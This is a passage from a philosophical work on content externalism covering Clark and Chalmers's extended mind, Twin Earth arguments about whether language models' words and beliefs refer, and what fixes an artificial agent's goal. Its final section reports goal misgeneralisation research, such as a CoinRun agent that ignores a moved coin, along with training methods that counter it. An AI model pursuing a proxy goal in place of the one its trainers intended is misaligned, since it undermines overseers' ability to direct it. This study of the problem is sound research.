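A prospector's map affects where he digs while he is digging. The chemistry of the water in Oscar's lakes does not affect him in this way, since he would have made the same movements if the lakes had contained XYZ. David Chalmers, who also proposed the scenario theory of narrow content, and Andy Clark based a new kind of externalism on this contrast.

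In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) call the externalism of Putnam and Burge passive because the outside facts it relies on are far away or in the past. Clark and Chalmers do not try to settle whether such facts help explain what people do. Their own view, active externalism, concerns things a person is using now, such as a notebook or a screen. Removing or altering one of these may change the person's behaviour completely, even if nothing inside the person has been changed.

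### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically just like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so he and Otto move differently, unlike Oscar and his twin.

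If we describe only what is inside Otto, we can predict that he will take out his notebook, but not where he will go next. We also miss that he heads for 53rd Street from any starting point whenever he wants to visit the museum, and that he would go somewhere else if he corrected the entry. Finally, we cannot say what he has in common with Inga, whose brain stores an address that his does not.

An individualist can recover these regularities by mentioning the notebook separately. On this account, Otto walks to 53rd Street because he wants to visit the museum and believes that its address is in his notebook, which lists that street. Clark and Chalmers object that this takes "one step too many". We do not explain Inga's walk by her belief that her memory contains the address, and Otto relies on his notebook as automatically as Inga relies on her memory.

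None of this conflicts with the argument that inner states screen off the outside world. Once Otto has read the page, his inner state determines his next step, and the notebook has affected him only through his eyes. The same was true of the road signs that sent Oscar east to Cleveland and his twin west, and nobody counts a road sign as part of a driver's mind. Clark and Chalmers therefore have to say what is special about the notebook. They list four features:

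- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether belief requires the last of these, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

### Turning shapes on a screen

Clark and Chalmers also used evidence from the video game Tetris, in which shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen. The player shifts and turns each shape to help fill a row. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the time of every keystroke as people played and tested how fast players could turn the shapes in their heads. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays as a standard theory of skill would suggest. It identifies the shape,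 decides where to put it, plans the moves and only then acts.

A player who worked like this would turn a shape only as often as necessary. A shape with four orientations arrives in a random one, so it should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, or 1.5 on average. People turned the shapes more than this. Occasionally they began within 100 milliseconds, before the whole shape was visible and before they could have decided where to put it.

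Kirsh and Maglio concluded that players turn shapes partly to make thinking easier. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. They estimated that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. At medium speed a shape falls one square every 150 milliseconds, so using the button saves the time it takes to fall three to six squares.

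The estimate for mental turning is rough. It comes from a pilot study with three players, who saw two shapes side by side and pressed a button to show whether they were the same or mirror images. The figure seems to include the time they took to look at both shapes and respond, so the turning itself may be faster.

Two of the players' habits are better evidence, because neither helps to put a shape in place. Players turned a half-visible shape more often when they could not tell from its visible part and its column which shape it was. Turning it could reveal the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. In about 1 per cent of drops straight to the bottom, players first moved the shape to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Intermediate players dropped shapes from about 13 squares up on average, but from about 19 when they had made this check, which makes sense because the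 column is harder to judge from higher up.

Kirsh and Maglio call these epistemic actions, which improve a person's thinking, as opposed to pragmatic actions, which bring a physical goal closer. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, they found that people undid a larger share of their moves as they got better at the game. Other researchers later sampled a wide range of players and found that such actions became rarer with expertise, so it is unclear how far they indicate skill.

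Clark and Chalmers drew the bolder conclusion that turning the shape with the button can itself be part of thinking. They imagined three players. One turns the shape in his head, another presses the button, and a third, in the future, has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly count as thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no reason apart from its location to treat it differently. But Kirsh and Maglio's results do not require this conclusion. In their own model, processes inside the player trigger a turn and then work on what the player sees as a result. The screen is essential to the explanation, but it can still be something the player looks at rather than part of his thinking.

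### Computing on paper

Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, had already proposed a similar view, starting from the theory that thinking is computation. Fodor had inferred from this theory that psychology should be narrow, because the same computations go on in both twins. Wilson objects that this follows only if the whole computing system is inside the person, and he thinks some computing systems include part of the surroundings.

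His example is multiplication on paper. To multiply 347 by 28, most people work out 347 × 8 = 2,776 and write it down, write 347 × 20 = 6,940 underneath, and add the two to get 9,716. Suppose two people are in exactly the same inner state just before they add, but a smudge has turned one person's 2,776 into 2,716. That person will get 9,656. The stage the calculation has reached depends partly on the paper, so it does not supervene on what is inside the person.

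The standard account of computation does not require a device's states to be inside a skull. Segal seems to accept that a computation could extend beyond a person. But he thinks that, in fact, a whole person is the largest integrated computing system available, and that a person and his surroundings do not form one together.

An individualist can describe the multiplication as a series of small computations in the head, each of which takes what the person sees on the paper as its input. This description predicts the same answers as Wilson's, but his better explains how people multiply large numbers, because long multiplication is a method for working with written figures and few people could do it in their heads. Wilson allows that individualism may be true of some mental processes.

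### A mind that uses tools

Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), argues that we can explain all such behaviour by a mind that is inside the body and uses tools. He calls this the hypothesis of embedded cognition. On this view, thinking depends heavily on the surroundings, and in unexpected ways. For example, if a man wants to speak to his friend and she is the only other person in the room, he can find her by looking for something that moves, without comparing what he sees with a detailed mental picture of her. The layout of the room saves him work, but it is not part of his mind.

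Rupert adds that understanding something may require knowing about things that are not part of it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, we need to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He thinks that if the two hypotheses explain behaviour equally well, we should prefer the embedded one because it requires less change in what we already believe.

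The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a related objection, that interacting closely with a mind does not make something part of it. They also argue that thoughts have meaning without relying on conventions, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed how to use letters and numerals. This difference between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory is real, but it does not obviously matter when explaining Otto's walk, since he would take the same route however the ink got its meaning.

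Rupert's argument about telephone numbers is more damaging. Otto can easily ring directory enquiries, would do so whenever he needed a number, and would accept whatever the operator told him. By the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, he therefore already believes every listing in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this result because it requires him to have consciously accepted the numbers, and he hasn't. But conscious acceptance presumably happens in his head. If a notebook entry counts as his belief only because of something that happened there, it seems more natural to say that he uses the notebook than that it is part of his mind. Rupert grants that this is not a contradiction, since a mind with parts outside the head could still have a privileged part inside it.

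Rupert also doubts that notebooks and brains store information in similar enough ways for psychologists to treat them as one kind of memory. People in a long conversation have to keep track of what everyone has said. Doing this on paper, writing and turning pages between remarks, would ruin the conversation. A theory of conversation therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of storage. We could define memory broadly enough to include both, but he thinks such a broad category would explain very little.

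Clark and Chalmers could reply that their broad notion of belief explains why Otto and Inga both go to 53rd Street. But explaining other things Otto does requires the extra step they wanted to leave out. He may stop under a street lamp to read the address, or turn back because he has left his notebook at home. They point out that Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, but different things interfere with the two kinds of storage. Darkness stops Otto and not Inga, and we can't explain this without mentioning the notebook.

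### Otto and the burglar

Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, compares this argument with Williamson's claim that knowledge explains some actions better than belief does. Only Clark and Chalmers make a claim about where the physical basis of a mental state lies, but an opponent of either view wants to split the state into an inner part that explains the behaviour and an outer fact that does not. On that analysis, the burglar's knowledge would become a belief plus some facts about the diamond, and Otto's belief would become a belief about his notebook plus a fact about what is written there.

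According to Drayson, both replies appeal to generality. Williamson's bus would have killed the man whatever its colour, and Otto would likewise have walked to 53rd Street if he had circled the museum on a map, had the address tattooed on his arm or remembered it. "He believed that the museum was on 53rd Street" explains his walk in all these cases, while an explanation that mentions writing in a notebook applies only when he used one.

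Drayson concludes that anyone who accepts one argument should accept the other, unless they differ in a relevant way. This is a problem for Clark, who later argued that the notebook is the physical bearer of Otto's belief. On theories of this kind, only the bearer's physical or functional properties affect behaviour, not the belief's truth. But on Williamson's account, truth is part of what distinguishes knowledge from belief. So Clark would have to reject the argument from generality for knowledge while keeping it for Otto.

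Drayson admits that Clark and Chalmers speak of simplicity and usefulness, not generality, and she mentions critics of both arguments. One critic, Åsa Wikforss, suggests that Otto's actions are more complex than Inga's and so need a more complex explanation.

Another explanation is just as general but leaves open where the mind ends. Otto and Inga each have ready access to a trusted record that the museum is on 53rd Street. This explanation covers the notebook, the map, the tattoo and ordinary memory. It gives us a reason to group Otto with Inga, but not to count his notebook as part of his mind. Williamson's argument does not require tools to be part of the mind either. A prospector may know where gold lies only because he has an accurate map, and his knowledge can explain his success even if the map is not part of his mind.

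### Causes and parts

One can therefore accept that outside things explain much of behaviour and still deny that they are parts of the mind. There is good evidence that they help explain behaviour. The Tetris players pressed keys to get information from the screen, the smudge changed the answer to the sum, and Otto and Twin Otto went to different streets. The evidence that they are parts of the mind is weaker, because Rupert's hypothesis predicts the same behaviour in each case. In later work, Wilson discusses whether the dispute over extended minds is merely about words. Clark and Chalmers think it is not, because it affects scientists' methods. But a scientist who accepts Rupert's view can study the same players with the same screens.

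Counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind may even help individualists. An individualist who draws the mind's boundary at the skin must treat Otto and Twin Otto as exact internal duplicates, and has to look beyond what they share to explain why they walk to different streets. One who accepts the extended mind can say that the two men are not duplicates, because their notebooks differ, and could still say that exact duplicates, notebooks included, behave alike. Clark and Chalmers make a similar point in a footnote, where they describe the difference between the two men as one in the kind of content that is normally internal to a thinker, with the notebook counted here as part of the thinker.

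## What are an AI system's beliefs about?

Computer programs, unlike people, often have exact duplicates, so it is easy to build a Twin Earth case around a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In training, the program predicts the next piece of each passage in a large collection of text. After each round of predictions, it slightly changes a very long list of numbers, called its weights, to improve its predictions. The final weights depend only on the starting weights, the text, the order in which the program reads it and the details of the arithmetic.

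Suppose laboratories on Earth and Twin Earth train the same network from the same starting weights. Each uses everything written on its planet before 1750, and the two collections match letter for letter. (Later books would differ, because chemists on the two planets would report different formulas.) The laboratories end up with identical weights, so the two models give identical answers.

If "water" in each model's answers refers to the local liquid, the same answer can be true on Earth and false on Twin Earth. Suppose that one author on each planet guessed, without any evidence, that water is made of exactly two simpler substances, and that both models repeat the guess. The Earth model's answer is true, because water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. If XYZ consists of three elements, the Twin Earth model's answer is false, although nothing in either computer explains the difference. Most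 answers, such as that rivers carry water to the sea, would be true on both planets, but the people checking them would have to look at different rivers.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) describes a similar pair of physically identical thinkers who have no senses and know the world only through language. He holds that the one on Earth refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. He sees no obvious reason why the same wouldn't be true of language models, "if language models can refer at all".

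### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give an externalist argument that language models' words can refer. They imagine that ants might happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", or that a student called Luke might text it to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

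Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contains this mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel instead. If Luke's beliefs determined what his words refer to, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

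A model might have read the same sentence, but sceptics object that it receives only strings of symbols, and that a symbol's shape does not settle what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the strings in the training text to refer to things. This history can settle what a word refers to even for a user who knows nothing about the history, as it does for Luke. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to exchange messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano.

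Izzy is human, so a sceptic can say that he has something a model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and they leave open whether it does.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to other kinds of AI system. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank tells her that the program adjusted its weights until its outputs were close to the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

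*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) attributes to Cappelen and Dever the view that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, even if it intends nothing. On this view, "water" refers to H2O in one model's answers and to XYZ in the other's.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Kripke, whose work on names inspired these arguments, thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor, even though he got it from people who were. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues on this basis that Kripke's theory does not easily show that language models can refer to things.

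Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need an intention of this sort, provided that it is as undemanding as a young child's, but they do not say whether models have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models do not, and that models' outputs therefore mean nothing. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, but her statement is still false because she meant the animal.

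Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing that could settle what it means in this way. It breaks text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often not whole words, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training then rewards the model only for predicting tokens. They think that if the model has beliefs at all, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to occur together.

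Neither point is decisive. The number for "bat" is only the input, and later stages of the network combine it with information from the surrounding words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so something inside them must differ between the two uses of the name. That difference might play part of the role that Sita's intention plays. On the second point, the states a process produces need not be about what the process rewards. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most of our beliefs are not about descendants.

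Another of Ostertag's arguments does not depend on intentions. The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O on Earth and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ in that history. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because wherever people used the word for H2O, oxygen was present too. Deferring to chemists does not solve the problem, because even they do not use the word for exactly one thing. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept liquid that would be unsuitable for an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

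History can still explain the difference between the twin models, but this argument shows that something else also helps to determine what a word refers to. One candidate is how people use the word. They say that they pour water and swim in it, but they don't say these things about oxygen. The training text is full of such patterns, and a model's answers follow them. If these patterns are enough, the word's shared role in the text would determine that it refers to a liquid for both twin models, and its different history for each would determine which liquid.

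### Photocopies and invented names

Words can also refer when whatever produced them had no intention to refer. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference, because the copy's reference depends on the original author's.

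A language model doesn't simply copy, since it often writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think these sentences can still have derivative meaning, because the individual words come from the training text and the model combines them in ways that depend on whether that text makes sense. A model that learned from gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. By contrast, a program that copies single words at random might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The name would refer to Shakespeare, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

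Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with an example much like the twin training runs. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on either would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to whether a text is intelligible. But the texts in this example are intelligible to the people who speak the language, so it does not show what would happen if the texts stopped making sense. It does show that weights alone do not determine meaning, which an externalist already accepts.

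Lederman and Mahowald find a harder problem for their own account. They asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied the use from its training text. They also propose asking a model to draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. They expected models to succeed, but did not test how reliably they do.

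If such names refer only derivatively, their reference must depend on some other human intention. It might be that of the people who rated the model's answers during training, the model's makers, the person who typed the request, or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each suggestion. For example, if a random generator had produced the same request by chance, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to refer to him.

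Someone who compares models to libraries could answer that "Marion Starlight" is short for a description whose words already have a history, such as "the member of the Committee of Public Safety who did these things". This would also explain how identical models on Earth and Twin Earth could invent the same name but describe different men, if each planet had its own Robespierre and its own Committee. But it doesn't explain what makes the name short for that description if neither the model nor anyone else intended it to be.

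### Checking answers for truth

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. In their view, people use words to refer to things, but the words themselves do not refer. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same marks, and the difference is that the reader supposes Luke meant something by them.

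Baggio and Murphy also think that the history of words helps explain what only some of them refer to. "Peano" can be traced back to a man, but it is less clear what "democracy" could be traced back to. "Here" refers to the place where the speaker is, and a language model is not obviously anywhere. They do not think an internalist theory can give models' words a meaning either, because on such a theory meaning comes from cognitive systems that models lack.

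But Baggio and Murphy see a danger in simply denying that models' words refer. Suppose a model writes a biography of Peano which wrongly states that he taught in Bologna. If "Peano" refers to nobody in that text, the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation, and other readers may interpret it differently. This would make it hard for the public to hold such texts to account. They suggest that a model's text can be about electrons, for example, without referring to them. The text is about whatever it would have been about if a person had written it.

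For the twin models, the answer depends on which person that would be. If Putnam is right, an author on Earth would have been writing about H2O and an author on Twin Earth about XYZ, so the suggestion gives the same result as externalism. Baggio and Murphy would not put it this way, since they side with Putnam's critics.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would let readers choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from. If someone on Earth received the twin model's answers by mistake, she could read them as English and find them just as useful as her own model's, because the words are the same. She would need to know their source only if she wanted to judge the twin model rather than just use its answers.

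### What reading the weights can show

Lucie also asks her bank what a number inside SmartCredit, 13,483, represents about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing on its own and is only one step in a long calculation. Even if we know what the final score stands for, we may not know what any of the steps that produced it stand for.

Rhee finds the same gap in externalist accounts of language models. These accounts explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but not what inner organisation allows the inherited reference to guide the model's behaviour. For example, the twin models' words have different histories, but everything that produces their answers is the same, so the difference in history cannot guide either model's behaviour.

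Rhee suggests that a "referential profile" guides them. For the name "Golden Gate Bridge", this profile would include connections with a particular bridge, its city, its appearance and its history. People build such profiles through perception, memory and conversation. Their writing contains traces of these profiles, and training turns those traces into relations among numbers. These relations are spread over many weights, which may also serve other profiles. Rhee calls the result a derivative form of reference and does not claim that it is like human reference.

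One way to study this organisation is with a probe, a small program that learns to classify a model's internal activity. A researcher gives the model many sentences, labels each one true or false, and records the activity at one stage of the network as a list of numbers, **h**. A simple probe multiplies each of these by a weight of its own from a list **w**, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability:

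*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w**·**h** + *b*)</sup>)

The researcher adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for most of the true sentences and close to 0 for most of the false ones. If the sum for a new sentence is 2.2, the probe gives it a probability of 0.90. The researcher may be tempted to report that the model believes the sentence.

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may not be detecting the model's beliefs. It may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how commonly a claim is written. The information may also be present in the activity without affecting what the model does, which the researcher can test by changing the activity in the direction that **w** picks out and seeing whether the model's answers change. Beliefs can also be false. If every text in the collection credited Peano with Gödel's proof, the model, if it had beliefs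 about the matter, would presumably believe that the proof was Peano's. A probe that correctly classified that claim as false would then be wrong about what the model believed.

Even a probe that passed all these tests could not distinguish the twin models, because a given sentence produces exactly the same activity in both. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.90 to "Water is made of two simpler substances" for both models. A researcher on Earth might report a true belief about H2O, and a colleague on Twin Earth might report a false belief about XYZ. The researchers know which liquid to mention only because they know where the training text came from.

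The overall pattern of a model's activity has the same limitation. Chalmers describes studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which suggest that a model trained on text about colours or directions arranges them internally in nearly the same way as a model that also handles images. This is good evidence that text contains a lot of information about how colours and directions are related. But these relations alone do not settle which internal state stands for which colour or direction. If we rotate all the labels on a compass by a quarter turn, the angles between them stay the same. Something outside the pattern, such as the history of the word "north", has to settle which point is north.

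An internal state found by a probe therefore needs a link to water before we can call it a belief about water. According to Rhee, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such a state must carry information about something in the world and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. In a language model, training would be the selection process. They think a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this link. A camera would not help distinguish the twin models anyway, since H2O and XYZ look the same in photographs.

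It is less clear that this proposal gives the twin models different contents. Training on Earth kept the state for "water" because it helped predict text about a liquid that people drink, wash in and sail on. The liquid's chemical make-up did not affect the text, so it did not affect which weights training kept. Dretske's account of learning had the same difficulty with Oscar, who learned to reach for a glass because the liquid in it was drinkable. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the Earth texts in fact carried information about H2O. An opponent could reply that the state's function is to carry information about watery liquids in general, or only about words.

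### Having beliefs at all

None of this shows that a language model has beliefs. The photocopied name refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier has no beliefs. Likewise, even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer to things such as water, the model may have no beliefs about water or anything else.

Lederman and Mahowald approach this question through interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. We don't explain an apple's fall by a desire to reach the ground, because gravity better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. But it is much easier to explain why a person buys coffee by her desire for it than by the biology of her cells. If the best explanation of a model's use of the name "Marion Starlight" is that the model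 intended it for Robespierre, an interpretationist has some evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have such states.

Other philosophers require more. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that intending might require consciousness, an understanding of other minds and goals of one's own. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a system from thinking, though it would limit what the system could think about colours, for instance. He does not argue that language models think, and he says other objections, such as that thought requires biology or consciousness, need separate answers.

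Interpretationism implies that either both twin models have beliefs or neither does, because they behave in the same way in every situation. A theory based only on their internal workings would also have to treat them alike. A researcher with only one model's weights could gather evidence about whether it has beliefs and how they affect its answers. If it does have beliefs, and if Putnam and Burge are right about content, she would also need to know which planet the weights came from to say which liquid those beliefs are about.

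## What settles which goal an artificial agent has?

Many programs play games, steer robots or run commands on other computers, and people usually explain what such a program does by citing its goal. If the words of two identical language models can refer to different liquids, perhaps two identical programs can also have different goals. Daniel Dennett approached this question through two much simpler machines, a drinks machine and a thermostat.

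### Two simple machines

A drinks machine made in the United States tests each coin. When a coin passes, the machine enters a particular state and releases a drink. We can say that this state registers a US quarter, and that the machine makes a mistake when a worthless metal disc puts it in this state.

Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so an ordinary drinks machine could not distinguish the two coins. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same state in both countries. In the United States this would be a mistake, but in Panama it is what the owner wants, and a US quarter is now the wrong coin.

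Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought the difference lies in what people chose the machine for. If a Panamanian drinks company picked it because it would accept quarter-balboas, it registers them correctly from the first coin. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its state means nothing at first but acquires meaning once somebody puts the machine to use.

Many philosophers would accept this for a drinks machine, because its purpose comes from people. Dennett went further and applied the same rules to people. Suppose we take Jones to a planet where another species looks just like horses, and he sees one of these animals. Fodor, Burge and Dretske thought there is a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse, whereas Dennett thought we can only choose the most useful way to describe him.

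The thermostat example comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). We might say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room warm. But the same device, connected to other equipment, could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. From its inner workings alone, we could tell that it acts whenever some quantity is too low, but not which quantity.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do. Eventually we can hardly interpret it as doing anything except heating a room, although Dennett says other interpretations are always possible in principle.

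A richly connected device is also harder to move without changing its inner state. The simple thermostat would work the same way if somebody wired it to a train. A person taken to another planet would soon be in a different inner state, unless that planet was almost an exact copy of Earth. Twin Earth cases therefore become harder, though not impossible, to construct as an agent gains more links to the world. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar and not its counterpart on Twin Earth, and this still depends on where you are.

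### The coin at the end of the level

People choose a drinks machine for a job it already does. A trained program is a harder case, because it may learn to do something nobody chose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of this. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

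In their main experiment, the program played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

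Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a program keeps its skills in new surroundings but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. In the game *CoinRun*, counting collected coins is a poor way to measure this, because a program running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar program and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained program's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

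We can express what the new test adds as a comparison of two hypotheses, that the program's goal is to go right and that its goal is to get the coin. By Bayes's rule:

P(right given path) / P(coin given path) = [P(path given right) / P(path given coin)] × [P(right) / P(coin)]

In the training levels, both goals lead to the same path, so the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1 and observing the program there doesn't change the odds. Suppose that, once the coin has moved, a program going for the coin would miss it in one level in 20, while a program going right would miss it in half of them. Each miss then multiplies the odds in favour of going right by 10, so three misses multiply them by 1,000.

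Twin Earth is different because Oscar and his twin would make the same movements wherever we put them, so the first ratio stays at 1 in every possible test. The CoinRun program's weights determined that it would run past a moved coin before anyone moved it. The difference between going right and going for the coin was already inside the program, and the researchers only had to find a level that revealed it.

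The program might have had a third goal, reaching the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which ruled out that goal. However, the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, while the actor, the part that chooses the moves, carried on to the right. To say which goal the whole program had, we have to decide whether to go by its estimates or its moves, and only its moves predict where it will run.

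A small change to the experiment gives a real pair of twins. Suppose two laboratories train identical networks on the same levels. One rewards its network for touching the coin, and the other for reaching the right-hand end. In training, both events happen at the same moment, so the networks receive the same rewards and end up with the same weights, like the twin language models. When somebody moves the coin, both networks run past it to the right-hand end. The first laboratory regards this as a failure and the second as a success.

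If the trainers' purpose settles the goal, as the owner's purpose did for the drinks machine, the first network is trying to get the coin and doing it badly. But knowing that goal does not help us predict what the network does. "It goes right" predicts the behaviour of both networks, and we need the trainers' purpose only to say which of them has gone wrong.

### Training that separates goals

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a program that was trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then found coins anywhere in the level.

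This works only if the trainers know which two goals to separate. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a method that doesn't need this knowledge. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in one corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy there is also a best way of pursuing the true goal.

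Let π be a rule for choosing actions, θ a level, and *V*(π; θ) the reward that the rule can expect in that level. The regret of the rule is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible rule:

*G*(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerance.

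They propose keeping the worst regret small instead. A second program searches for levels in which the mouse does badly, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will soon meet many levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In theory, if training gets close enough to the smallest possible worst regret, the mouse will do well on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but did not always succeed.

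The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels. It also cannot teach an agent a distinction that the agent cannot detect. If H2O and XYZ gave a robot the same inputs, no amount of reward would teach it to fetch H2O rather than XYZ.

A program may also keep traces of goals that its trainers have since replaced. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve had a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 first learned one goal and then another. The researchers then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, 100 times per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

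The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even if that stage did not involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, training in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

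Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So there is no simple rule about which features a program will pick up.

Brown and Young also predicted the agents' preferences with some success from their training histories, using a simple model of how each stage of training changes preferences. This does not make the preferences wide, since another agent with the same weights would make the same choices whatever its history. Training records are useful because researchers usually have them and can't yet read an agent's preferences from millions of weights.

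### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

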